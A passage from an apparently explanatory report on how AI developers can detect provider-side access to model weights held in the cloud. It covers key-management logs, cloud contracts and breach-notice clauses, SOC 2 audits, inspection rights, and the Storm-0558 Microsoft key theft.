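Encryption can produce a separate record, because someone who copies an encrypted checkpoint also needs a key to read it. Large clouds usually use two layers of keys, an arrangement called envelope encryption. If D is a data key and x is the checkpoint file, the storage service stores the encrypted file

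c = Enc_D(x).

A key management service then encrypts the data key with a master key M:

w = Enc_M(D).

The storage service keeps c and w together. To read the file later, it sends w to the key service, which checks the caller's permission, decrypts w and returns D. The storage service then uses D to decrypt c. The key service handles only short keys, not the 810 gigabytes of weights, and the master key can stay inside it. Each request to the key service can also produce a log entry.

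In a toy version, encryption adds the key to the data and keeps only the last digit. Suppose the file is 7, the data key is 5 and the master key is 8. The encrypted file is 2, because 7 + 5 = 12, and the encrypted data key is 3, because 5 + 8 = 13. An engineer who copies the disk gets 2 and 3. With a real cipher, the engineer couldn't recover the file from these without sending a request to the key service, which would log it. But an engineer who already had the data key, 5, could turn 2 back into 7 without sending a request.

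### Who holds the master key

When a key is provider-managed, the provider creates the master key and decides when to use it. This protects the data if someone steals a disk, but gives the customer little control over the key. According to AWS's *Encrypting data at rest*, temporary "scratch" Lustre file systems can use only provider-managed keys. Customers can choose their own key for persistent file systems.

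A customer-managed key usually stays in the provider's key service, and the provider's machines do the decryption, but the tenant sets the key's permissions, can read the log of its use and can disable it. Google Cloud added customer-managed keys to Managed Lustre in January 2026, where they protect both file contents and file names.

The tenant can also keep the master key in an external key manager, outside the provider. Google's systems then have to send the key manager a request whenever they need a data key decrypted. The main advantage for detection is that the key manager keeps its own log, which an intruder inside Google's systems could not delete without also breaking into the key manager.

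If an external key stays unreachable for more than an hour, Google suspends the Lustre file system that depends on it, according to Google Cloud's *Customer-managed encryption keys for Managed Lustre*. The customer continues to pay for the file system, and after four months Google may be unable to restore it. The suspension would stop any training run that uses the file system.

For objects in Cloud Storage, customers can also supply a key with each request. Thales' *Google Cloud Platform Customer Supplied Encryption Key* explains that Google keeps only a hash of the key, to check that the customer has sent the right one. Google's systems still hold the key briefly while handling the request.

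### A checkpoint of 1,000 files

The number of key-use events depends heavily on how the storage service manages data keys. Suppose one program, using one role in the tenant's AWS account, reads each of the 1,000 checkpoint files once.

If the files are in S3 under a customer-managed key, with a separate data key for each file, S3 calls the key service every time somebody requests an object. AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys* describes this as the behaviour without a bucket key. CloudTrail should then show about 1,000 key events, each identifying an object. If the program fetched every file in ten parts, there could be about 10,000.

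With a bucket key, S3 obtains a short-lived key for the whole bucket and uses it to protect the data keys, so it can decrypt many data keys without a new call. AWS says this can cut the cost of key requests by up to 99%. At that rate, 1,000 requests would fall to about 10. The log could contain as few as one event, with the bucket listed instead of the file.

S3 fetches a bucket-level key at least once for each requester, and it treats different roles or accounts as different requesters. Four roles reading the same files would therefore produce at least four events. Reading checkpoints written over several weeks could produce more, because they may depend on several bucket-level keys, each of which S3 would have to fetch again.

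Bucket keys also weaken control over access. While S3 reuses a bucket key, it doesn't check each read against the master key's access policy. If a developer removes a role's permission to use the master key, the role's reads might continue for a while unless the developer also removes its permission to read the bucket.

If the same files are on an AWS Elastic Block Store (EBS) volume, the key service releases the volume's data key when the tenant attaches the volume to a server. AWS's *How Amazon EBS encryption works* explains that the decrypted data key stays in memory until the tenant detaches the volume, so the program can read all 1,000 files once or fifty times without another key event.

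| Set-up | Key events for reading 1,000 files once | What the key log identifies |
|---|---|---|
| S3 with a data key for each object | About 1,000, or more if the program fetches files in parts | The object |
| S3 with a bucket key | At least 1, and perhaps about 10 | The bucket |
| EBS volume, already attached | 0 | Nothing about the reads |

For its most valuable checkpoints, a developer could use a bucket without a bucket key and turn on both the S3 log and the key log. Each read in the S3 log should then have a matching event in the key log. A key event with no matching read would be worth raising with AWS, since it might mean something had decrypted a checkpoint without going through the ordinary interface. The extra key requests cost money, but the bill should be small for a bucket that holds only finished checkpoints.

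### Google's reasons for using a key

A key event usually doesn't show why the provider needed the data. Google tries to provide this information with Key Access Justifications, which attaches a reason code to each request to use a customer's key. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications*, customers can get it only through Assured Workloads, Google's product for customers with regulatory or data sovereignty requirements. Depending on the package, they may only see the codes in a log, or they may also be able to set a policy that refuses requests with certain codes.

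Google Cloud's *View and act on justifications* includes a sample log entry for a decryption. The entry gives the reason as "CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS", meaning that the customer's own account made the request. It also lists the two reasons the customer's policy allows and shows that Google enforced the policy. Google logs the reason only after the operation, so customers can't use the log to block an operation, but they can block one with a policy on the key.

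Some codes would be very useful to a developer looking for provider activity. Those in Google Cloud's *Justification reason codes* include:

- GOOGLE_INITIATED_SERVICE, when staff debug a system or repair a storage failure.
- GOOGLE_INITIATED_REVIEW, when Google investigates security, fraud or abuse.
- THIRD_PARTY_DATA_REQUEST, when Google responds to a legal demand.
- GOOGLE_INITIATED_SYSTEM_OPERATION, when Google's software indexes, caches or backs up data.

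Google adds the prefix "MODIFIED" to a request by the customer or an automated system if a Google administrator has reset the organisation's most powerful account in the past seven days, or if Google has used emergency access on something in the same project or folder. An insider might reset a customer's account to pose as the customer. Few provider records are designed to detect that kind of impersonation, but this prefix would warn the customer that an apparently ordinary read could be false.

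Customers learn much less from other codes. During some internal faults, Google uses CUSTOMER_AUTHORIZED_WORKFLOW_SERVICING, which can mean the customer's own access, an automated job or access by support staff. Google recommends that customers allow it, because refusing it could cause an outage. Refusing GOOGLE_INITIATED_SYSTEM_OPERATION makes the service unavailable. An intruder who got malicious code into an automated storage system could therefore use a code that the customer cannot refuse without risking an outage.

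The reason given for a key request also comes from Google's own systems, even when the key is held outside Google. An external key manager can independently record when Google asked for a key, but it cannot independently check why. The default policies in Thales' *Managing Google EKM Endpoint Policies* allow every client and every supported reason, so a customer that leaves them unchanged gets a record of requests but refuses none.

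### When customer-held keys reveal provider access

Customer-held keys let customers see and control the provider's access to data, as providers and key management companies often say, but only if the provider needs a new key release to decrypt the data. If the provider can already reach the plaintext or a working data key, the customer's keys neither reveal nor prevent its access. The same checkpoint can be in either situation, depending on where it is and whether anyone is using it.

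Suppose the 1,000 files have been in an object store for a month and nobody has read them. An engineer who replaces a failing disk can copy the encrypted files without leaving an entry in the key log, but can't read them. Decrypting them requires a request to the key service, which should appear in the log. If an external key manager holds the master key, the tenant gets evidence that the provider's staff can't easily erase. If the customer-managed key is held inside the provider, an intruder who controlled the key service might be able to use the key and suppress the log entry.

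A running Lustre file system is different because the service decrypts files as programs read them, so it has to keep working keys available. Google's one-hour allowance for an unreachable external key supports this, since the file system could hardly run for that hour if each read needed the external key. An engineer with root access to a file server might therefore read a checkpoint without a new request to the key manager, and the external log would then show no sign of the read.

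AWS's network volumes fall between these cases. When a tenant attaches an encrypted volume, the key service decrypts the data key, then re-encrypts it for one host. According to AWS's *Putting the pieces together*, only that host's Nitro card can decrypt the key. The card keeps the key in volatile memory and encrypts every block before sending it to the storage servers.

If this works as AWS describes, an engineer at the storage servers sees only encrypted blocks. Decrypting them on another host would require a new key release, which AWS says requires recent authorisation by the customer. But anyone who took over the Nitro card on the GPU server would have the live key, and the key log would have no entries after the volume was attached. NCC Group's review of Nitro did not cover those cards.

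Disabling the master key doesn't remove a data key that is already in use. AWS warns that disabling the key has no immediate effect on an attached EBS volume and recommends detaching the volume first. Google suspends a Lustre file system within a few minutes of the customer disabling its key, but the servers can take up to 30 minutes to shut down. A developer that suspects an intruder would have to allow for this delay.

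Key logs are therefore most useful for checkpoints that nobody should be reading, and much less useful during a training run, when the weights are most exposed. After the run, a developer could move the final checkpoint to an object store, delete the copies on the parallel file system and detach any volumes. There would then be little normal key use beyond occasional backups and checks by the provider, so an unexpected request would stand out.

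### Encrypting before upload

A tenant can avoid much of this problem by encrypting each checkpoint on its own server before sending it to storage. The provider's storage administrators, replication jobs and backup systems then handle only encrypted files, so the tenant no longer needs a log of their reads to protect the contents. AWS suggests a version of this for network volumes, in which the tenant's operating system uses an encrypted file system on top of the provider's own encryption.

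The key still has to be in the GPU server's memory while the training program writes or reloads a checkpoint, so a hypervisor administrator might be able to take it. A developer that uses confidential virtual machines can have an external key manager release the key only after attestation. Thales also lets customers limit these releases to named machines, projects and zones.

The tenant could also reduce the damage from a stolen server key by using a new data key for every checkpoint, encrypting that data key with a public key, and keeping the matching private key on a system outside the provider. The GPU server could then write checkpoints but couldn't read old ones after it had deleted their data keys. To restart the run, the server would have to request one key from the tenant's system, and the tenant would log that request.

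Encryption takes fairly little computing time. If one processor core encrypts two gigabytes per second, the 810 gigabytes of weights would take 405 seconds on a single core, but less than half a second if 1,000 servers each encrypted one file. The actual delay depends on how well the developer's software spreads the work. Some storage systems move data directly between GPU memory and storage, as Saturn Cloud reports for GMI Cloud. Encrypting on the CPU would rule out that direct transfer, so a developer that wanted to keep it would have to encrypt on the GPU.

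Managing the keys is more of a burden. Every restart depends on the tenant's key system, and thousands of GPUs would sit idle if it failed. The developer needs backups of the keys in more than one place, because a lost key makes the checkpoint useless. The developer also has to adapt every program that reads checkpoints, including those for evaluation and deployment, and an intruder could steal the key from any program that receives it.

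Tenant-side encryption also doesn't stop a provider employee from deleting files or replacing a new checkpoint with an older one. Authenticated encryption lets the tenant detect an altered file, but an old file would still pass the check because it was valid when the tenant wrote it. To catch the substitution, the tenant has to keep a list of expected hashes and version numbers outside the provider's storage.

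## What contracts, audits and breach notices add

If an intruder gets past a developer's encryption and leaves no trace in the developer's own logs, the developer has to learn of it from the provider. A contract can require the provider to report intrusions, and an audit can give some assurance that the provider would detect them.

### CoreWeave's agreements with OpenAI and Meta

Contracts between AI developers and their hosts are usually private, but CoreWeave has filed some of its contracts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI OpCo, LLC, which the two chief executives signed in May 2025, covers bare-metal machines. Its *Master Services Agreement* with Meta Platforms, Inc., from December 2023, covers CoreWeave's cloud services more generally. The terms of the two agreements differ a good deal.

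In both public copies, CoreWeave has replaced the terms it treats as private with asterisks, including its exact deadline for reporting a security incident. It has also given only the titles of the exhibits. One exhibit to each agreement sets out CoreWeave's security standards, and any detailed promise about logging would probably be there. The order forms for particular purchases could also change the terms, since they override the rest of each agreement.

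Under its agreement with OpenAI, CoreWeave may not access or intercept the data that OpenAI stores or creates on the machines except to comply with the law or a binding legal demand, and it must give OpenAI written notice first. The clause has no exception for repairs, so an engineer who opened a checkpoint while fixing a disk would apparently breach the agreement.

Meta accepted looser terms, which let CoreWeave access Meta's data as necessary to provide its services. Another clause lets CoreWeave access and disclose information for purposes that include security investigations, technical problems and support requests, with reasonable notice to Meta where the law allows. That clause is muddled, beginning with disclosure to governments and ending with customer support, so it's unclear how often Meta would receive notice.

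Like other promises about access, these clauses don't by themselves produce a record. They won't alert a customer when an insider copies a checkpoint, because the insider won't send the required written notice first.

OpenAI gets some information about physical work on its machines. CoreWeave has to announce planned maintenance at least five business days ahead, or 24 hours ahead if the work is critical. The two companies also promise to agree on a ticketing process for repairs by data-centre technicians. OpenAI could compare the tickets and notices with the times its servers went offline and ask about any outage that neither explains. This check would not detect an intruder who altered firmware during a genuine repair.

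The same agreement requires CoreWeave to monitor its systems for breaches and suspicious activity, including unauthorised entry to its facilities. CoreWeave must provide information about its security standards on reasonable request, but no clause in the published text entitles OpenAI to the monitoring logs.

OpenAI might be able to get them by requesting a new feature. CoreWeave has to provide a requested feature unless that is technologically or commercially impracticable, and OpenAI pays the cost plus a margin. The agreement treats a request for stricter security standards as a feature request, so OpenAI could ask for, say, a feed of every BMC login on its own servers. The two companies would still have to sign a separate order or addendum. Meta's agreement has a weaker version, under which CoreWeave "may choose" to provide a feature it considers feasible.

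OpenAI may also test CoreWeave's systems for weaknesses. This right is unusual, since the NSA says customers usually cannot test a cloud's infrastructure. OpenAI must take reasonable care not to cause an incident and must promptly give CoreWeave the results, most of which become CoreWeave's confidential information. Such a test could show, for example, that one tenant can reach another's baseboard management controller (BMC), but not whether anyone has already done so.

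### What happens after an incident

Both agreements define a security incident broadly enough to cover model weights. The Meta agreement's definition includes unauthorised access to confidential information, which expressly includes everything Meta uploads or creates on the service. The OpenAI agreement's definition also refers to confidential information, a term that doesn't list customer data separately but covers proprietary technical material that the other party should understand to be confidential. It would be hard to argue that this excludes unreleased model weights.

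The OpenAI agreement may not cover all suspected incidents. It defines an incident as unauthorised access to the information, or to a subcontractor's facilities "associated with" it. The second part is useful because OpenAI would not have to show that the intruder saw any data, but it applies only to subcontractors. If an intruder got into one of CoreWeave's own buildings and nobody could tell whether they had reached OpenAI's data, the definition might not cover it.

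Meta's agreement also covers breaches of CoreWeave's safeguards, regardless of who runs the building, but seemingly only if they count as a security breach under privacy and security laws. If an intruder reached a management network and then left, that might not count.

Once CoreWeave knows of an incident, it has to email OpenAI, describe what happened, cooperate fully with OpenAI's investigation and preserve all related records and other evidence. The duty to preserve evidence could matter most to an investigator, because logs would otherwise keep expiring under ordinary retention limits. It doesn't help with logs that expired before anyone noticed the intruder.

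CoreWeave has to tell Meta which of its resources the incident affected and send further details as they become available. It must also give Meta "any and all information" about the incident that Meta needs to meet its duties under data protection law, but a theft of weights might not create any such duties.

Who pays for a security incident can also depend on the evidence. CoreWeave must indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims over an incident to the extent that CoreWeave's breach of its security standards caused it. CoreWeave's agreement with another customer, unnamed in the public copy, covers such claims except to the extent that the customer's side caused the incident. Establishing what went wrong inside CoreWeave matters more under OpenAI's agreement, and most of the records that would show this belong to CoreWeave.

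### When the notice clock starts

In OpenAI's agreement with CoreWeave, the deadline for reporting an incident runs from when CoreWeave becomes aware of it, and in Meta's, from when CoreWeave discovers it, not from the intrusion itself. This is partly unavoidable, since a provider can't report an incident it doesn't know about, but a provider with poor monitoring can meet every deadline and still tell its customers long after the intrusion.

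The word "aware" can also mean several things. Suppose an intruder uses a provider engineer's account to copy a developer's checkpoint on 1 March, and the contract gives the provider 72 hours to send a notice.

| Date | What happens at the provider | Notice due if the clock starts here | Days since the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 April | Security software flags the engineer's account | 13 April | 43 |
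| 14 April | An analyst confirms that somebody misused the account | 17 April | 47 |
| 2 May | Investigators find that the intruder opened the developer's checkpoint | 5 May | 65 |

The provider could defend the last date by arguing that it did not know until 2 May that the incident involved this customer. The developer would prefer the first date. On 5 May, an audit log with 90 days of retention would still cover the day of the theft, but only for another 25 days. CoreWeave's seven-day logs would have stopped covering that day before the security software raised any alarm.

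Under European data protection law, an organisation becomes "aware" of a breach when it has a reasonable degree of certainty that an incident has compromised personal data, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 9/2022* (2023). The Board also expects a short investigation to establish this. Both CoreWeave agreements are under New York law, however, and a New York court would not have to follow that guidance when reading a contract about model weights.

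The OpenAI agreement also requires CoreWeave to act when it "is notified of" an incident. If OpenAI, a security researcher or the police tell CoreWeave about a stolen checkpoint, CoreWeave could hardly claim that the time limit hadn't started because its own systems had missed the theft.

OpenAI has to tell CoreWeave about an incident affecting CoreWeave's services, systems or confidential information within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. Asterisks hide CoreWeave's deadline for notifying OpenAI, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI negotiated a shorter one.

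A developer can improve such a breach-notice clause without asking for anything technically difficult. The notice period could start when the provider reasonably suspects a breach. The clause could also require an early warning if the provider finds an intruder on any system with access to the developer's machines or storage, even if it doesn't yet know what the intruder did. The provider would send more false alarms, but that seems a good trade for a company that keeps valuable model weights on those machines.

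### Standard terms at Nebius, Crusoe and Google

Smaller developers usually accept a provider's standard terms, and those terms are often about personal data. Nebius' *Data Processing Agreement*, in the version effective from September 2026, requires Nebius to notify customers without undue delay after it becomes aware of a security breach, but sets no maximum number of hours. The agreement defines a breach as unauthorised access to personal data in the customer's content, or the loss or alteration of that data.

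The theft of a training dataset scraped from the web would fairly clearly require a breach notice, because the dataset is full of names and other personal details. The model trained on it may be worth far more, but its weights are numbers, so it is less clear that their theft would require one. A lawyer could argue that the weights contain personal data because models can memorise parts of their training text, but a developer would not want to depend on that argument while an intruder was still in the provider's network.

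Nebius's current services agreement may give customers a better clause. It defines confidential information as any of the disclosing party's information, including technical information and source code. Each party must notify the other immediately if it has "reason to believe" that somebody with access to such information has violated the agreement's terms or intends to. This duty covers suspected violations, whether or not they involve personal data. The clause seems best suited to a dishonest employee, and a developer should ask Nebius to confirm that it also covers model weights and outside intruders. The confidentiality duties last only three years from disclosure.

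The customer's duty to share logs is more explicit than the provider's. After a security incident, a Nebius customer must cooperate fully with the investigation and provide relevant logs. The March 2026 version of the agreement required this only when the customer had caused the incident and the platform had been compromised. The current version has neither condition, and the clause doesn't require Nebius to share its own logs with the customer.

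CoreWeave defines "Processed Customer Data" more narrowly in its standard terms than in its agreements with OpenAI and Meta. In those agreements, the phrase means essentially everything the customer uploads, creates or stores on the service. In a December 2024 version of CoreWeave's *Data Processing Agreement*, it means only personal data. A developer that knows the phrase from the OpenAI and Meta agreements could believe the standard terms protect much more of its data than they do.

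Crusoe's current terms treat the data customers upload as confidential. Crusoe (2026) promises to access or use the data only to provide its services and support or as the customer instructs. It also reserves the right to review customers' data and applications when investigating possible violations of its acceptable use policy. In a May 2024 version of its *Data Processing and Security Terms*, Crusoe promised to notify customers "promptly" after becoming aware of a data incident but did not specify a number of hours.

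Among the hyperscalers, Google has a separate clause on incident notices and another that lets customers object to new subprocessors, the outside companies that handle personal data for Google. Its *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* also requires customers that process personal data on someone else's behalf to forward Google's incident notices promptly and without undue delay.

When a developer rents from a company that rents from another, a breach notice may have to be forwarded along the chain. Each company can take time to become aware of the incident, work out which of its customers are affected and write its own notice. Even short delays can add up, and the developer can enforce only the deadline in its own contract.

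The table compares the two filed CoreWeave agreements with Nebius's standard terms.

| Term | CoreWeave and OpenAI | CoreWeave and Meta | Nebius standard terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information that the incident clause covers | Confidential information | Confidential information, expressly including customer data | Personal data; a separate clause covers misuse of confidential information |
| Start of the clock | Awareness | Discovery | Awareness |
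| Time allowed | "Without undue delay"; exact limit redacted | "Immediately"; exact limit redacted | "Without undue delay"; no number |
| Duty to preserve evidence | Yes | None in the published text | None stated in the incident clause |
| Testing or inspection by the customer | Security testing | None in the published text | Outside auditor, once a year |
| Subcontractors | Approval for core work, except by CoreWeave's affiliates | Approval for any of the work | 15 days' notice of new companies that handle personal data |

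### Subcontractors and storage suppliers

Approval rights help a developer find out whose employees could reach its machines. CoreWeave needs Meta's written approval before it subcontracts any part of the services. It needs OpenAI's approval only for work materially related to its performance, and not when the subcontractor is a company in its own group. OpenAI had already approved certain subcontractors when it signed, but their names are withheld in the filing.

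If a Nebius customer objects to a new subprocessor on reasonable data protection grounds and the two sides can't agree, the customer can end the affected services and get a refund for the unused part. This right gives little leverage to a developer in the middle of a training run, because it may be impossible to move work running on thousands of GPUs to another cloud within a few weeks.

Published lists of subprocessors can give customers information that technical documentation leaves out. In July 2024, Crusoe listed Lightbits as its block storage provider among the outside companies that might have access to certain customer data. This gives a developer reason to ask about Lightbits and to check whether Crusoe's incident notices would cover an intrusion that began at a supplier, though the list doesn't show what access Lightbits employees had in practice.

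### What a SOC 2 report tests

Customers who ask for evidence that a provider follows its own security rules usually get a SOC 2 report. An accounting firm writes the report under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The firm compares the provider's controls, such as its procedures for approving staff access, with criteria for security and sometimes for other areas such as availability and confidentiality. The provider decides which services the report covers.

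Crusoe had a Type I examination in December 2023, in which the auditor assessed the design of its controls at a single point in time. It later completed a Type II examination, in which the auditor tested how well the controls operated over a period, which is commonly three to twelve months.

An auditor usually can't check every event in the audit period. For a control that operates many times, the auditor asks for a list of all the occasions, picks a sample and looks for evidence that the provider followed its procedure in each sampled case. The sample size depends on the auditor's judgement and on how often the control operates.

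Suppose a provider approved 2,000 requests for staff access in a year and the auditor checks 25 at random. The chance that the sample includes one particular request is

25 / 2,000 = 1.25%.

If an insider made 10 improper requests, the chance that the auditor picks at least one is roughly

1 − (1 − 0.0125)¹⁰ ≈ 12%.

Even then, the auditor would probably check whether the request had a reason and a manager's approval. An insider who used a genuine repair ticket would have both, so the request would pass.

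Access that bypassed the approval system can't be in the sample, because it isn't on the list of 2,000. An auditor might catch it through another test, such as comparing the accounts on a server with the list of people who should have them. But that comparison would also look normal if the intruder used an existing account.

A developer can therefore learn from a SOC 2 Type II report that the provider has an approval procedure and mostly follows it. A provider that can't show even that much is a poor place to keep model weights. The report normally contains test results for the provider's controls rather than a history of each customer's machines, so the developer can't use it to find out whether anybody opened its checkpoint on a given day.

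Developers should also check a report's scope and the period it covers. The report may exclude companies that the provider depends on, such as the owner of a colocation site, and refer readers to those companies' own reports. If the period ended in September, a report that arrived in December would not cover an intrusion in November.

OpenAI's agreement requires CoreWeave to apply safeguards at least as rigorous as the applicable industry standards, such as SOC 2 and those of ISO, the international standards body. CoreWeave must also monitor for intruders and report incidents, even if it meets those standards.

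### The right to send an inspector

An inspection can be more specific than a SOC 2 report because the customer chooses the questions. Nebius lets customers appoint an independent, qualified auditor once per calendar year. The customer must give 30 days' notice, and Nebius may charge the customer for any additional costs. The inspection takes place during business hours under confidentiality and security restrictions.

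The inspection is meant to verify that Nebius complies with its data processing agreement, which covers personal data. An auditor could reasonably ask about access to a training dataset containing people's names, but Nebius could object to questions about BMC firmware on servers that hold only weights. In practice, many of the same controls protect both personal data and weights.

Thirty days' notice is also long during an incident, because an insider who heard about the inspection would have a month to prepare and some logs would expire before the auditor arrived. A developer could ask for an annual inspection with notice and an urgent one after a suspected incident. The contract could also oblige the provider to preserve logs from the moment the developer requests an inspection.

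Banks and other financial companies have stronger rights in the European Union. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required their contracts for critical or important technology services to give the company, an auditor it appoints and its regulator rights of access, inspection and audit. If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the parties can agree on another form of assurance.

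The law gives AI developers the same rights only if they fall under it as financial companies. But it shows that large cloud providers can sign contracts that include inspection rights, and that other tenants' privacy need not rule out inspection.

### Why providers keep raw logs to themselves

Providers have good reasons not to hand over everything they record, most obviously other tenants' privacy. OpenAI and Meta are competitors, and both have signed agreements with CoreWeave that protect their confidential information. If they used the same storage servers, each company could learn from an unfiltered log of those servers when the other saved its checkpoints, how large they were and perhaps how often its training runs failed.

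Logs can also expose a provider's defences. From a list of alerts, a reader can learn what the security team looks for and, from the quiet periods between them, what it misses. Many neoclouds accept customers they know little about, so an attacker could rent a few GPUs just to read the logs. An intruder in an honest tenant's systems could also read whatever feed the tenant receives.

Another reason is that technicians may not want thousands of customers to know their names and working hours. Raw telemetry from a large cluster is also bulky and hard to interpret, and a customer who mistakes a routine firmware check for an attack will take up the security team's time.

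Providers may also worry about liability, because a log could help a customer prove that the provider broke its security standards and therefore owes the customer money. That worry is understandable, but it also gives customers a reason to ask for the log.

Nebius, for example, says in its data processing agreement that it logs security-relevant and administrative activity in the systems it controls, while its cloud customers can view and export events from a separate audit log. For Token Factory, its other main service, which runs AI models for customers, Nebius explicitly says that what customers can observe is distinct from its internal security logging.

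A filtered feed would meet many of these objections. The provider could send each tenant only the events on its own servers, replace employees' names with stable codes, and leave out the rules that produced each alert. This should be fairly easy on a dedicated bare-metal cluster, where a BMC login or firmware update on a server concerns only one tenant. Delaying the feed by a few hours would make it less useful to an attacker testing the defences.

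Activity on shared systems is harder to filter by tenant. When an engineer logs in to a storage server that holds files for 50 tenants, the login doesn't belong to any one of them. The provider could tell all 50 that an administrator had been on the server, without saying why. Many of these notices would be about harmless repairs, but a tenant with other grounds for suspicion could still ask about a login.

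Filtering also lets the provider control what the tenant sees. An intruder who controlled the filter could remove an entry before it reached the tenant, and a hash chain over the filtered feed would not reveal the gap.

An independent inspector could check the feed against the raw logs. The inspector would work on the provider's premises or on one of its computers, much as NCC Group's consultants read AWS's internal documents without taking copies. The developer could give the inspector its server numbers and repair-ticket dates and ask, for example, whether anybody had used a BMC outside those dates. The inspector would answer yes or no and give details only about the developer's own machines.

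For this to work well, the provider would have to send the inspector a hash of each day's logs when it wrote them, so that the inspector could detect later changes. The inspector still couldn't find access that the provider never recorded, and the developer would have to trust the inspector's competence, but the developer would no longer depend entirely on what the provider says.

### What developers promise about their hosts

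Some frontier developers have published commitments on how they will protect model weights, and a few of these apply to rented machines. The 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, one of the more direct, required Anthropic to document how models that needed its third level of safeguards would meet its security criteria even in a partner's environment with different protections. This made Anthropic responsible for examining its hosts, but it did not guarantee that those hosts would provide particular logs or that the public would see the documentation.

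*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, proposes a more detailed scale of five security levels, defined by the attackers that a developer could probably stop. The first level covers amateurs, the third covers criminal groups and insiders, and the fifth covers the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Google DeepMind used these levels in its 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* to recommend how tightly it should secure models with dangerous capabilities.

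The RAND researchers recommend keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them, using confidential computing to protect them while they are in use, and running a programme against insider threats. A developer can apply these measures to its own staff, but it doesn't manage the provider's staff.

A developer that claims to meet the third level on a rented cluster is therefore also claiming something about another company's employees. It could support that claim, without helping an attacker much, by stating whether its hosting contracts cover weights as well as personal data, how soon the provider must report a suspected intrusion, and whether anyone outside the provider can inspect the access logs.

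## How past provider-side failures came to light

A contract clause requiring the provider to report intrusions is useful only if somebody notices them. In June 2023 the US State Department discovered that intruders were reading its email hosted by Microsoft, which had not noticed the intrusion.

### A stolen Microsoft key and a customer's alert

The intruders, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys. When a user logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, or digital pass, and signs it with a secret key. The mail service checks the signature before opening the mailbox. Anyone who has the key can make a valid token for any user without knowing a password.

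The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts, found that Microsoft had created this key in 2016 for consumer accounts and had planned to retire it in March 2021. A flaw in how Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, checked tokens let the key also open business and government mailboxes. The Board concluded that the intruders could reach essentially any Exchange Online account. They broke into mailboxes at 22 organisations and into 503 personal accounts, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

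The State Department's security team first saw something odd on 15 June. The next day, an alert the team had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", went off several times. The alert used MailItemsAccessed, a log of mailbox access, to flag access by any application that didn't normally open the department's mailboxes. It had raised false alarms before, and this activity could also have been normal, but the department investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

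The log showed only that an unusual application had opened some mail, not that anyone had stolen a key, but this was enough to start the investigation. Microsoft at first assumed that the intruders had used stolen passwords or infected devices, and did not discover until 26 June that its identity system had not issued the tokens. The US cybersecurity agency CISA later recreated the attack as far as it could without the key and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided creating entries in that log.

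This worked because the intruders, though they used a stolen provider key, read the mail through an interface that kept a log for customers. A developer's closest equivalent is the log of reads from an object store. That log should show the reads if somebody forged the developer's credentials and downloaded a checkpoint through the storage API, but not if somebody copied the checkpoint directly from the provider's disks.

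### Customers without the log

The State Department could read the MailItemsAccessed log because it paid for Microsoft's G5 licence, which included extra logging. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that few, if any, of the other victims had paid for this logging. Even customers with the log seldom analysed it in detail because of its size.

The Commerce Department did not have the licence, and learned of the intrusion from Microsoft on 23 June. Microsoft first dated the theft of Commerce's data to 21 June, but audit logs it provided later showed that the intruders had first got in on 6 June. Commerce asked for the logs behind Microsoft's findings to make its own assessment, and received some portions and a list of network addresses to search for. Microsoft then switched on the extra logging, but could not supply the earlier entries because it had never collected them for Commerce.

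Victims in the United Kingdom had the same problem. Without the extra logs, the country's National Cyber Security Centre could not verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity. It also spent the first two days of its investigation collecting phones and other devices from victims, because Microsoft's early advice suggested that the intruders were stealing tokens from those devices.

Some people whose accounts the intruders had opened did not realise what Microsoft's warnings meant. US congressman Don Bacon thought an email asking him to change his password looked fraudulent, so he changed the password without using the link. He learned about the intrusion from the FBI a month later. A developer could avoid this confusion by agreeing with its provider in advance who will receive breach notices and how to check that they are genuine.

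### What Microsoft could not reconstruct

Microsoft dated the first access to 15 May. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that an earlier start was possible because Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for 30 days. The State Department raised its first concern 31 days after 15 May, so 15 May may be the start of the surviving logs rather than the start of the intrusion.

The theft of the key is even harder to date. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (September 2023) reported that a signing system had crashed in April 2021 and saved a copy of its memory, called a crash dump, with the key inside. Staff had then moved the dump to a less protected network, where the intruders could reach it through an engineer's account. But Microsoft added that, because of its retention policies, "we don't have logs with specific evidence of this exfiltration".

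Soon afterwards Microsoft realised it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key. It told the Board in November 2023 but did not correct its public account until March 2024, when it said it had found no such dump but still considered a similar route the most likely. By then it had drawn up 46 hypotheses, ranging from an insider to a quantum computer that could break the encryption.

*Storm-0558 Update*, from the cloud security company Wiz, called the gaps in the logs understandable because the activity might have stretched over two years. That explanation is fair for ordinary logs but less persuasive for records of access to a key that could open almost any customer's mailbox, since those records would be small compared with the mail logs of all those customers.

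The Board recommended that cloud providers log all access to such keys and keep those logs for as long as the key is in use, plus at least two years. It also recommended that providers log any access to a customer's business data, including access by the provider itself, give the customer these logs free of charge, and keep them for at least six months by default. The 90-day audit logs at Crusoe, AWS and Azure don't meet that six-month minimum. Google's Access Transparency comes closest to meeting the recommendation on logging the provider's own access, but it leaves out access by automated systems.

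### More logs, then a gap in them

In July 2023, after more than a year of talks with CISA, Microsoft announced that it would stop charging extra for some of its logs. According to Microsoft's *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*, customers with its standard audit service would get detailed logs of email access and more than 30 other types of log data. Microsoft also raised the default retention period for these customers from 90 days to 180. Customers with the premium service kept a default of one year, which they can extend to ten. In February 2024, CISA announced that all federal agencies using the audit service would get the new logs, whatever licence they had.

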